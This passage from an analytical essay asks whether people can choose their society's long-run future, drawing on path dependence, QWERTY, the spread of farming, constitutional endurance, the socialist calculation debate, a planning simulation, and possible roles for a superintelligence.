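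In his main model, half of the adopters prefer technology A and half prefer B, they arrive in random order, and each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical version in which people get a benefit of 10 from their preferred technology and 8 from the other, plus 1 for every ten people who have already adopted it. When one technology leads by more than 20 adopters, even people who would have preferred its rival choose it. Until then, the lead moves up and down like a running count of heads minus tails in coin tosses, so it eventually passes that point, on average after about 440 adoptions. From then on everyone chooses the leader, unlike in the urn model, where red and blue usually both keep a share.

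The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose A gives each adopter a return of 10 at first, rising by 1 for every ten people who adopt it, while B's return starts at 4 and rises by 3. After 90 adoptions of either, B's return would be 31 and A's would be 19. But the first person chooses A because its return is higher at the time, and so does each person after them. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not undo the result, and that expectations can strengthen it because people choose what they think others will choose.

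The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that a firm that owned B could sell it below cost to early adopters and make its profit later. This works if somebody owns B and knows how good it will become. As Puffert points out, Arthur's model is meant for cases where nobody does. A government can sometimes end lock-in too. On one night in 1967, Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right. Individual drivers could never have switched safely, so people who are locked in when they choose separately may still be able to change course by acting together.

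### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged his typewriter's keys to stop its metal arms from jamming. In 1880 the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals soon offered layouts that David considers more sensible. But when touch typing arrived, teachers taught it on QWERTY. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn, so rival manufacturers switched to QWERTY, which had become the standard by the mid-1890s.

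David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as evidence that the market had chosen badly. The experiments supposedly showed that retraining typists on August Dvorak's keyboard layout would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), concluded instead that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. *Typing Errors* (1996), their shorter account in Reason, describes their long search for the Navy report. In the Navy experiment, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's layout improved from 32 to 56 words a minute, or 75%, while 18 who practised on QWERTY improved by only 28%. But the experimenters compared the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four, which hid much of its progress, while they compared single tests for the Dvorak group. Dvorak, who held the patent on his layout,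 reportedly ran the experiment himself.

A more careful government test in 1956 had the opposite result. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the Dvorak layout as they had on QWERTY. After that they improved more slowly than a matched group practising on QWERTY.

Liebowitz and Margolis also found newspaper reports of typists winning contests on rival machines, so QWERTY did face serious competition. But Puffert notes that this does not affect David's explanation of why QWERTY won, which depends on who taught typing. Manufacturers could have trained people on other layouts, but Liebowitz and Margolis offer no evidence that any did in the decisive years. Estimates of the advantage of Dvorak's layout over QWERTY also differ. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that put it at 2 to 6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman put it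 at about 10%.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) disputes the idea that QWERTY was an accident. In early typewriters the arms hung in a ring, and two neighbouring arms were likely to jam if the typist struck their keys in quick succession. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words, consecutive letters have neighbouring arms only 146 times with QWERTY, against 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. This is strong evidence of careful design. There is less evidence of what else the designers intended, because the roughly 600 letters and documents that Galbraith and Kay examined contain little about the keyboard.

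David's account of how QWERTY spread is plausible, but his claim that it is much worse than the alternatives has not held up. If Galbraith and Kay are right, the layout was chosen deliberately and has outlived its purpose, since people now use it on phones, which have no metal arms to jam. Its persistence is weak evidence that society could get stuck with something disastrous. Typists have little reason to relearn for a gain of a few per cent, but people suffering under a terrible arrangement have strong reasons to change it together.

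### Farming

The spread of farming, Assadi's main example of a change that nobody chose, had far higher stakes. Archaeologists can check his claims that early farmers were in worse health than foragers and that farming spread because farmers displaced other people.

Much of the evidence on health comes from skeletons. Adults tend to be shorter if they were ill or hungry as children. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses of populations across Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. Men in South Asia became about 9 centimetres shorter, according to *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians*. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) studied 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and describes a recovery that took about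 6,000 years.

Teeth are a second kind of evidence, because hunger and illness in childhood can leave defects in the enamel. The rate of these defects rose from about 40% to 70% in the Nile Basin when farming began, according to earlier research cited in *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin*. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* lists likely causes, including failed harvests, a narrower diet, and infections that spread more easily in permanent settlements.

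*Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) reports that the differences between foragers and farmers varied by region, and that in many regions they were much smaller than the classic studies suggested. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and that genetic height fell sharply when farming arrived, so some early farmers were short because of their ancestry, regardless of their diet.

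Health is also hard to infer from bones, a problem James Wood and colleagues called the "osteological paradox" in 1992. A child who dies quickly of an infection leaves an undamaged skeleton, while a child who lives with one for years leaves a damaged skeleton. More damage can therefore mean that more people survived. Early farmers were probably less healthy on average, but the loss varied a great deal from place to place, and nobody can measure it precisely.

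The claim about displacement has become stronger, at least for Europe. *Ancient genomics* reports that ancient DNA points to migration as the main way farming spread there. DNA can't show how often the farmers fought the foragers, and some foragers joined them. But the farmers would not have needed to win many battles to displace the foragers, because small differences in growth compound. If two populations start out equal and one grows just 0.1 percentage points a year faster, it will be 20 times as large after 3,000 years. In a village of 500, that difference is one extra person every two years, which few villagers would notice.

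In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), David Graeber and David Wengrow dispute the idea that farming trapped everyone who tried it. They argue that people experimented with farming for thousands of years and that some deliberately gave it up. In Britain, for example, the ancestors of the people who built Stonehenge had stopped growing cereals and gone back to gathering hazelnuts, although they kept their cattle. This is a good correction, but a community that gave up its fields had no say over whether its neighbours farmed. Farmers ended up with nearly all the good land anyway, although no one had chosen that overall outcome.

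### Constitutions

A constitution is a more direct attempt to choose the future, since its framers write down how they want later generations to govern themselves. In a 1787 passage that Assadi cites, John Adams predicted that America's new institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years".

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, estimates that half of national constitutions since 1789 last no more than about 19 years, and only around a fifth reach the age of 50. By coincidence, Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because he calculated that most of the adults who had agreed to it would be dead by then.

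The American constitution has been in force for 237 years. If every constitution faced the same constant risk, with half disappearing every 19 years, the chance of any one lasting that long would be about one in 5,700. There have been fewer than about a thousand national constitutions, and most of them are much younger, so luck alone is unlikely to explain its survival. Either some constitutions are much sturdier than others, or the risk falls as they age.

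Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions tend to last longer if many groups took part in making them and if they are detailed and fairly easy to amend. The US Constitution is short and extremely hard to amend, but it has survived partly because judges and politicians keep reinterpreting it, so its text has lasted better than its original meaning.

A rule's effect can change even if nobody reinterprets it. The US founders gave every state two senators. In 1790 the largest state, Virginia, had about 13 times as many people as the smallest, Delaware. California now has nearly 70 times as many as Wyoming, so the same rule gives small states a much greater advantage than the founders agreed to. Some of them might have accepted a gap this large, but they never had to decide whether to.

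The founders also expected presidential electors to use their own judgement. Within a few elections, political parties were choosing electors who would vote as instructed. The United States still has electors, but they no longer deliberate as the founders intended.

### Creeds and persecutions

Some religious choices have lasted longer than any constitution. In 325 the emperor Constantine summoned bishops to Nicaea, in what is now Turkey, to settle a dispute about the nature of Christ. Most Christian churches still recite a creed based on their decision, in a version usually dated to 381. Constantine wanted unity, but the creed did not secure it. Western churches later added a word about the Holy Spirit, and the quarrel over that word helped divide Catholics from Orthodox Christians.

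Religions are a biased sample because nobody has counted the forgotten prophets and councils. The constitutional record is more useful in this respect because it includes the failures.

Some of the clearest successes are attempts to eliminate something. MacAskill's Forethought essay gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France that the Catholic Church considered heretical. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against them that lasted from 1209 to 1229, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. MacAskill says that about 200,000 Cathars died. That number is doubtful, since the crusaders also killed many Catholics, and the historian Mark Pegg questions whether there was ever an organised Cathar church. But whatever these people believed, nobody has continued their tradition.

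Destroying a tradition takes much less continuing effort than preserving one. People must pass a creed on to new believers in every generation, but those suppressing a sect can stop once the last person who knows its rites is dead. Suppression is therefore an unusually reliable way to affect the distant future, but it is a poor model for people who want to build something.

Innocent was less successful in his wider aims. The crusade helped the French crown take over the region, although he had not launched it for that purpose and died in 1216, long before it ended. He permanently removed one heresy, but the region became a stronghold of Protestantism in the sixteenth century.

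Chance also decided which persecutions succeeded. Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered the English to attend Catholic Mass. She died after five years on the throne, and her half-sister Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. Elizabeth reigned for 44 years, and England still has an established Protestant church. It might well have a Catholic one if Mary had lived as long as Elizabeth.

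### Measuring persistence over centuries

Economists have tried to go beyond such examples by testing whether differences between places in the distant past predict later ones. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared German towns where people had murdered Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50, after blaming them for the plague, with towns that had Jewish residents but no recorded massacre. In the towns with medieval massacres, attacks on Jews in the 1920s were about six times as likely, and the Nazi Party's share of the vote in 1928 was about 1.5 times as high.

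If hatred really persisted in these towns from the medieval massacres to elections six centuries later, nobody planned it. Parents and neighbours presumably passed on their prejudices, and in some places this stopped. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration.

Morgan Kelly questions the statistics behind this kind of research in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring towns resemble each other in religion, wealth, soil and much else, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. If a study covers 300 towns that form 30 clusters of ten near-identical neighbours, its true margin of error is about three times as large as a standard calculation implies. A result that seemed to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of arising by coincidence might actually have about a one-in-nine chance.

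Kelly tested 27 persistence studies from leading journals by replacing the historical variable with artificial noise in which nearby places had similar values. In most of the studies, the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the real history did. The studies' strong statistical significance is therefore poor evidence for their findings, though the findings may still be correct.

Voigtländer and Voth partly guard against the problem by comparing towns with others nearby. Their result also has a plausible mechanism and holds across several measures of antisemitism. But even perfect statistics would leave the difficulty that Mailler's two procedures illustrate. A town might have been violent in both periods because the first massacre shaped its culture, or because something older and more permanent about the town contributed to both.

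### Would the same patterns hold after AGI?

Most of these records come from societies that replace all their members every century. In an urn with turnover, where the number of balls is fixed and each new ball replaces a random old one, red's share keeps wandering until red either fills the urn or disappears. A population of mortal people who copy their views from each other is somewhat like this. A growing population of AGIs that never die and make copies of themselves would be closer to Pólya's original urn, in which the first few draws still matter after a billion more. This is only an analogy, since AGIs might change their minds and their owners might delete them.

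Constitutions have had a half-life of 19 years, but this is a poor guide to how long AGIs could enforce one. Many constitutions end in coups and revolutions, which AGIs loyal to the constitution would not join. Similarly, the English Reformation depended on how long Mary I and her half-sister Elizabeth I lived. Under a ruler who did not age, the outcome would not depend on that kind of luck.

The record is more informative about foresight. The framers of the American constitution lost control of the Senate because they failed to foresee how unequal the states would become in population, not because they died. An enforcer that never died would not have given them that foresight. Strict enforcement might even have made such mistakes harder to fix, because reinterpretation has helped Americans live with a text that is very difficult to amend.

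Founders who stayed alive, or an AGI that understood their aims, could notice when a rule no longer did what was intended and correct it. Innocent III had no such opportunity. But someone who keeps correcting the rules is making new choices, and must stay in power to make them. The most durable choices in the historical record, such as the wording of the creed, lasted without anyone having to stay in charge of them.

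## Economic models and simulations of central planning

Founders who keep correcting a society's course need to know what is happening in it and what their corrections will do. Since 1920, when Russia's new Soviet government was trying to replace markets with plans, economists have argued about whether any central authority can know enough. The argument matters most to people who want to specify and run a whole economy, and much less to those who want a constitution that only bans conquest and slavery, because its enforcers would not have to decide, for example, how much steel to make.

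### From Mises to Hayek

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate with a 1920 essay, later reissued as *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1990). He argued that a state that owned every mine and factory could not use them rationally. Suppose its engineers can bring water to a city through steel pipes or a brick aqueduct. They know how much steel and how many bricks each would take, but they have no common unit for comparing the two. In a market they would compare the costs in money, because firms bidding for steel and bricks give each a price. When the state owns everything, there is no bidding to set those prices.

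The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that the state could set prices and correct them by trial and error. Suppose a planning board prices steel at 10 a tonne, and factories ask for 80 tonnes but mills offer only 30. The board raises the price until the two amounts match, which happens at a price of 20, when both are 60 tonnes. By the 1960s Lange thought trial and error was unnecessary, because a computer could solve all the supply and demand equations in under a second.

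In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek agreed that planning would be a matter of pure logic for someone who had all the relevant facts, but argued that nobody has them all, because they exist only as scattered and often contradictory fragments in the minds of millions of people. Economists call this the knowledge problem, and a faster computer does not obviously solve it.

A planner must compute a plan, obtain the facts that go into it, and give people reasons to report those facts truthfully. AI may help with all three, but more with some than others.

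### Computing the plan

The standard tool for computing a plan is an equation from the economist Wassily Leontief:

x = Ax + d.

Here x is the total output of each industry, d is what households and other final users receive, and A records how much of each good the industries use up in making one unit of each other good. Suppose an economy produces only energy and steel, with

A = [[0.2, 0.3], [0.4, 0.1]] and d = (12, 6).

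The first row of A is the energy it takes to make one unit of energy (0.2) and one unit of steel (0.3). The second row is the steel each of them takes. Written out, the equation becomes

- energy: x₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 12
- steel: x₂ = 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 6

and the solution is x = (21, 16). The industries use up 9 of the 21 units of energy, which leaves 12 for households, and 10 of the 16 units of steel, which leaves 6.

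A computer can find the total outputs without algebra. It starts with the 12 units of energy and 6 of steel that households want and works out the inputs required to make them, which are 4.2 of energy and 5.4 of steel. Making those inputs takes another 2.46 of energy and 2.22 of steel, and so on. Each round eventually shrinks to about half the one before, and the running totals approach 21 and 16. The method works whenever the largest eigenvalue of A, which measures how fast the rounds shrink, is below 1, and here it is 0.5. If it were above 1, the economy would use up more than it made.

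The arithmetic stays easy in much larger economies. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) solved a version with 2,600 industries in 0.008 seconds. *Against Hayek* (Cockshott and Cottrell, 2007) defends planning partly by arguing that computers could handle millions of such equations.

Leontief's equation allows only one recipe for each good, so planners can't use it to choose between steel pipes and bricks. They can with linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered. It also gives each scarce resource a number equal to how much one more unit would improve the plan. These numbers can serve many of the functions of prices without anyone owning anything. Hayek himself thought a single mind with all the data would have to use such numbers. So if Mises meant no planner could ever compare steel with bricks, he was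 wrong. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, suggests that neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument that planning is impossible in principle.

### Where the numbers come from

Hayek's challenge is to explain where A and d come from, and what happens when they change. Suppose the boilers in the power stations start to wear out faster, so that a unit of energy takes 0.5 units of steel instead of 0.4. The right outputs are now about 22.1 units of energy and 18.9 of steel. A planner who hasn't heard about the boilers will still order 21 and 16, and households will get 3.9 units of steel instead of 6, a 35% loss caused by one outdated entry in the table.

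A mechanic at the power station probably knew about the boilers long before anyone in the capital did. Hayek called this kind of knowledge "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who fills the empty holds of passing steamers and someone who knows of an idle machine. Official statistics lose such knowledge because statisticians have to group together things that differ in quality or location. For example, a planning table may have one line for steel, even though a builder needs a specific beam at a specific site by Tuesday.

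Prices let people use such knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises and everyone who buys it uses less of it, without needing to know which happened. The few people who do know act on it, and their purchases move the price for the rest.

Hayek also wrote that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change". If nothing changed, planners could draw up one good plan and follow it for decades. Planning should therefore be easiest in a stagnant society, the kind that Finnveden and colleagues consider most likely to be permanent. Hayek's argument is a stronger objection to steering a society that keeps inventing things than to preserving a utopia that no longer changes.

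### Reasons to tell the truth

A planner can ask people for the missing facts, but they may lie, and more computing power alone will not correct their answers. A manager whose factory could make 120 tractors reports that it can make 100, because a higher figure would mean a higher quota next year. A hospital that needs 50 beds asks for 80, because it expects the planner to cut every request.

Economists have designed rules, called Groves mechanisms, under which participants do best by reporting honestly. Suppose two factories want the same machine, which is worth 10 to the first and 7 to the second. If the planner gives it to whichever reports the higher value, both will exaggerate. Suppose instead that the winner must pay the value the loser reported. The second factory could win by reporting 11, but it would pay 10 for a machine worth 7 to it. If both are honest, the first factory wins,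 pays 7, and gains 3.

The rule fails if the factories collude. The first could bribe the second to report zero and then get the machine for nothing. The rule also works only if managers care about their factories' money. And because the rule is an auction, a planner who relies on it has brought back part of the market.

AGI might do more than any such rule to encourage honesty. In the kind of institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, the factory managers would be AGIs that share the institution's goals, with no careers to protect and no reason to hide spare capacity. But human consumers would still have their own interests, and someone who wants a bigger flat could exaggerate a back problem. The planner could check such claims against medical records and camera footage, but only by watching people very closely.

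### When local knowledge can travel

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case against central planning by making local knowledge easier to pass on and by letting the centre process much more of it. They model a firm in which a headquarters works with two local managers, who might run cafés in a chain. Each café has equipment, such as ovens, and each manager knows the neighbourhood. The parties first agree who will own the equipment. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the regulars like. Finally, they bargain over the profit, and each party's share depends partly on what it could earn if the deal fell through.

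If the knowledge stays in the manager's head, she should own the ovens. Headquarters can't use them well without her, and owning them would let her run the café alone, which gives her more reason to learn about her customers. This restates Hayek's conclusion in terms of property.

If AI can record what she knows and send it to headquarters, the conclusion may reverse. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction from headquarters multiplies the value of extra effort, and let α be the share of that effort's value, before any such gain, that a manager could produce alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central ownership is better if

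λ > 1 + 3α.

A manager who could produce a fifth of the value alone has an α of 0.2, so headquarters should take over if coordination multiplies the value of effort by more than 1.6.

Headquarters may also be unable to keep track of every café. If there are N cafés and it can coordinate only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and the same α, λ must exceed about 12 if headquarters can handle only 10 cafés, 2.4 if it can handle 50, and 1.2 if it can handle them all. AI raises K, so it makes central control easier to justify. (Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can still be better when they fail.)

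Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries, and less freedom for local managers. They find early signs of all three in retail. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields installed a system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. In 1987 Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

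This is decent evidence that information technology has moved decisions towards headquarters, though mergers and private equity also helped the big chains grow. It is poor evidence about planning a whole economy, because a centrally planned chain can still learn what things are worth from the market around it, while a planner who ran everything would have no market to consult. Mrs. Fields, for example, bought flour and hired staff at market prices, and its customers could go elsewhere if the cookies were bad.

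The economist Avi Goldfarb discusses the model in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* and doubts that its results about firms carry over to Hayek's argument about socialism. He also thinks AI could encourage decentralization. Headquarters holds much of a franchise chain's unwritten knowledge, such as how to handle marketing or supply chains, while the franchise manual already covers local routines. If AI can copy know-how, a café owner could use it to copy the headquarters' skills and leave the chain. AI is spreading quickly, and by late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI.

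In their slides for a talk on the paper (2025), Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI may strengthen the periphery as much as the centre, but reply that single AI agents have often beaten complicated teams of agents. That evidence comes from 2025 systems doing small tasks, so it is a weak basis for predicting how a whole economy will be organised. Their better argument is that coordination has value of its own. A café owner who can forecast demand as well as headquarters still can't make a hundred other cafés order from the same supplier. Platforms such as Shopify, which Goldfarb mentions, provide some coordination while leaving the decisions to independent sellers, so who gains power from AI will depend partly on who owns the platforms.

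### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, rejects the case for AI planning in *AI won't fix central planning*, partly because of tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully put into words. For example, a bank manager may sense from a borrower's posture and rhythm of speech that something is wrong, but be unable to list the clues. The institute concedes that a model might learn to spot the same clues from video, but argues that it would lack the manager's stake in the outcome and place in the community.

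Such predictions have tended to be wrong. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used driving as an example of tacit skill, and cars can now drive themselves. An AGI could probably do the bank manager's job too. However, an AGI that had spent ten years in one branch would know things that an AGI at the ministry didn't. Machines can share what they learn far more easily than people can, but until the branch's AGI does so, its knowledge is as local as the manager's.

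The essay's other argument, that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts, is harder to answer. In 1979 Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman, although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. A planner with perfect records of everyone's wishes in 1978 would not have found the Walkman in them, because people didn't know they wanted one until they could buy it.

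But the planner could do what Morita did with the Walkman, and make some to see if people liked them. His example shows that someone has to experiment, but not that it has to be a private company. The advantage of a market is that inventors need only one backer to go ahead with an idea the authorities think is silly. A planner could get much the same benefit by giving thousands of people or AGIs their own budgets, but the more it let them decide, the less central its planning would be.

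A Cosmos Institute essay puts the burden of proof on those who would replace markets, because a society that dismantled its price system could not restore it if planning failed. That is a good reason to try planning in one industry before trying it everywhere, but not a reason to think planning will fail. A reader's comment on the institute's site adds that the essay's arguments rule out total planning but leave room for an economy far more centralised than today's. This seems right, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig claim no more than this.

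### Would the economy outgrow the planner?

AI also makes the economy more complicated. If billions of AI agents invent products, sign contracts and try to outwit one another, a planner with far better computers may understand no larger a share of the economy than Soviet planners did. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig briefly mention this as a "red queen" scenario, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place.

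Their formula supports the worry, because for large N the condition depends almost entirely on N/K, the number of units relative to the number the centre can handle. If AI multiplies both by a thousand, the case for central control is no better. AI strengthens that case only if the centre's capacity grows faster than the number of units it has to coordinate.

The difficulty of planning an economy depends on how much its parts affect one another. If any agent can affect any other, ten times as many agents means about a hundred times as many pairs to track. But most industries buy directly from only a few others. In Fernández Salguero's simulated economy, each of 150 sectors takes direct inputs from two or three others on average, so the work of balancing supplies would grow roughly in proportion to the number of sectors. Keeping track of goods should therefore stay manageable. Predicting how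 agents will respond once they have read the plan is much harder, because they may be as clever as the planner.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that AI will ever be good at this kind of prediction. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), he builds on a 1964 essay in which Hayek claimed that accurate prediction is impossible in sufficiently complex systems, whose parts influence one another. Sunstein claims only that AI is likely to fall short, but simple arithmetic shows why more capable AI might not predict much further ahead. If a forecast's error doubles every year, data a thousand times as precise will keep the forecast useful for only about ten more years.

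A planner can often manage without forecasts. Lange's board sets a price for steel, sees a shortage, and raises the price, and an AGI could make such corrections every second. But correction works badly when mistakes take decades to show or can't be undone, as is often true of decisions about the long-run shape of society. Sunstein's doubts about prediction are therefore a stronger argument against trying to choose the distant future than against planning next year's economy.

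A planner with enough power could also make planning easier by keeping the economy simple. It could limit how many AI agents anyone may run, or what those agents may trade. But people would lose whatever the banned agents would have invented.

### A simulated contest

Fernández Salguero tried to test planning against markets directly in a simulation. He generated artificial economies with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms, and had three systems run each one. The planner sees demand with an average error of about 3%, solves Leontief's equation, and gives priority to essential goods. In the market, firms respond to prices, which rise in a shortage and fall in a glut. The third system, a "meta-market", has smoother prices and more reserves than the ordinary market. A separate part of the program scores each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, corruption and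 pollution, and lower scores are better. Because people disagree about which losses matter most, he tried 25 sets of weights.

| Measure | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss in ten training worlds | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Mean loss in five held-out worlds | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Essential demand unmet in a fuel shortage | 8% | 78% | 67% |

The planner beat the meta-market in every world and under every set of weights. Fernández Salguero then used a search program to look for combinations of corruption, cyber attacks and other shocks that would make the planner lose. The search found none, although it ran for only 18 steps per type of world. The planner also won in all 100 further worlds.

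Fernández Salguero spends much of the paper explaining the flaws in his own test, which the planner can't lose. Only the planner uses the production matrix A. The market's firms don't buy inputs from one another, so they can't respond to a bottleneck in the network. In one typical world, 61 of the 150 sectors (40.7%) have no firm, close to the 59 or so expected when the program assigns 140 firms to sectors at random. Real entrepreneurs would start firms in an industry with customers and no sellers, but the simulation doesn't let new firms enter. The empty sectors explain only part of the 78% of essential demand that the market leaves unmet in a fuel shortage, since most sectors do have a firm.

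The scoring also favours the planner. The program fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, so even a planner that starved its opponents would score perfectly on rights. It counts all planned output as if it reached households. In the two-sector economy above, the planner would get credit for delivering 21 units of energy, although 9 of them had been used to make energy and steel. The planner also follows a rule to put essential goods first, which the scoring rewards, while the market gets no equivalent, such as public reserves or rationing.

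The held-out worlds were meant to guard against a system tuned to familiar conditions, but four of the five came from types that also appeared in training. The honesty test has a similar weakness. Exaggerating lowered a participant's score by 0.67 on average, but only because Fernández Salguero set heavy penalties and assumed that auditors would have a fairly accurate independent estimate of everyone's needs. A planner with such estimates would have little need for participants' own reports.

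The simulation confirms that solving the equations takes little computation. It provides almost no evidence on whether planners or markets do better, because its rules determine most of the answer. Nobody can say which would do better in a fair version, where both systems would buy inputs through the same network, firms could enter empty sectors, and only what people actually receive would count.

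### Choosing a distribution without running the economy

People may be able to choose a good deal about their society without planning production. According to the second welfare theorem, a central result in economics, a society can under certain conditions reach any efficient allocation by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. An allocation is efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

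Suppose Ann and Ben have 10 loaves and 10 bottles of wine between them, and each prefers equal amounts of both when their prices are equal. Ann starts with 9 loaves and 7 bottles, and Ben with 1 loaf and 3 bottles. If they trade one for one, Ann ends up with 8 of each and Ben with 2 of each. A government that thinks Ben should have more can transfer goods worth 4 loaves from Ann to him. After they trade again, Ann has 6 of each and Ben has 4 of each. The government can change how wealth is divided without knowing how either of them feels about wine.

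The second welfare theorem is attractive to anyone who wants to choose the shape of society without solving Hayek's problem. Voters could decide how equal the world after AGI should be and leave production to markets. But the theorem's conditions are demanding even now. Firms must not have average costs that keep falling as they grow, and AI companies come close to violating this because a model costs a lot to train and little to copy. The transfers used to redistribute wealth also must not change behaviour. An ordinary income tax does, because people can pay less by earning less. A tax on ability would require the government to find out how able people are, which they have a reason to hide.

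*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) lists seven conditions that the standard argument would need in an economy with superintelligent agents. One is the familiar requirement that suitable prices exist, and the others are about the agents. If Ben can copy himself, someone has to decide whether the copy is a new person who deserves a share. If an AI system persuades Ben after the transfer that he wants only wine, the old prices no longer lead to the chosen outcome, and it is unclear whether his earlier or later wishes should count. AI systems may also have preferences that vary with context or that they can rewrite, so officials would need a stable rule for which preferences to respect.

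Some rights have no price. If no amount of goods would compensate a mind for losing its right not to be edited, transfers of wealth can't replace that right, and the law must protect it directly. Finally, officials must be able to check that the outcome matches the one they chose, even though the agents they are checking may be more capable than they are.

Perrier proves that these conditions are necessary for the usual proof to work. He doesn't prove that redistribution and markets would fail without them, or estimate how much harm violating them would do. Some of the problems are old. Advertisers already change what people want, and democracies forbid people to sell their votes. But his argument undermines the hope that a society could settle the distribution of wealth and leave everything else alone. The society would also need rules about copying, persuasion and the editing of minds,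 and those rules would shape the future at least as much as the transfers of wealth.

### What the plan is for

In Leontief's equation, someone has to supply d, the final demand for each good. A computer can calculate that providing households with 12 units of energy and 6 of steel requires producing 21 and 16 in total, but not whether households should have those amounts. For ordinary goods, a planner could let people spend an income and see what they buy. This gives rich people's wishes more weight than poor people's, so someone still has to decide how incomes should differ.

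The economist Daron Acemoglu makes the political version of this point in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate. He doubts that AI could do everything markets do, but he worries more about who would control it. He argues that millions of Ukrainians starved in the early 1930s because Stalin used the information he had to extract as much grain as possible, not because he miscalculated, and that better computers would have helped him extract it. Acemoglu sees a similar risk in a few companies controlling the AI systems from which most people get their information, and he wants regulation to keep power dispersed.

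Hayek described the economic problem as using resources for "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". Prices reveal something about those ends when people can buy what they want, but little about people's views on questions that no one can settle through individual purchases, such as whether wild places that no one visits should survive, or whether parents should be free to design their children's characters.

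Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, finds the same difficulty inside software companies. A developer may know that a system keeps deleted data for 72 hours, and a manager may know how vulnerable its users are, yet neither notices a threat to privacy. Gogoll argues that such knowledge is as scattered as knowledge of tin supplies, but nothing like the price of tin brings it together. He is writing about firms, whereas a whole society also has parliaments, courts and newspapers to help gather this knowledge. But even a complete account of everyone's views would not settle whose should prevail when people disagree about what their society should aim for.

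## Philosophical analysis of a superintelligence that sets social goals

Some people hope that a superintelligence could settle such disagreements. Bostrom has suggested that human brains are so badly suited to philosophy that even the most famous philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs. A machine that reasoned far better might tell people what to aim for, or might pursue the right aims itself. Whether people would then have chosen their future depends on what they asked the machine to do.

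### Four jobs for a superintelligence

As an adviser, the system answers questions and people decide. A parliament might ask how a shorter working week would affect pensions, or which side of a moral dispute has the better arguments, and then vote. If the people could have rejected the advice, they have chosen the result. *Convergence and Compromise* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) points out that politicians pick advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is wrong. If people pick AI advisers the same way, better advice may not bring their views closer together.

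As an administrator, the system carries out goals that people give it, like the constitutional AGI that Finnveden and colleagues describe. The people who write the goals choose the future, but they choose less of it as the system has to decide more cases they didn't foresee. The arrangement may also be temporary. The LessWrong post *a problem shared by many different alignment targets* warns that building an AI that follows instructions doesn't stop anyone from later building one that rules without instructions.

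A superintelligence acting as an interpreter works out what goals people would have if they thought about them properly, and pursues those. People who adopt such a system have chosen a method without knowing what it will produce, so it is unclear whether they have chosen the result. The same uncertainty applies to a treaty whose long-run effects nobody foresaw.

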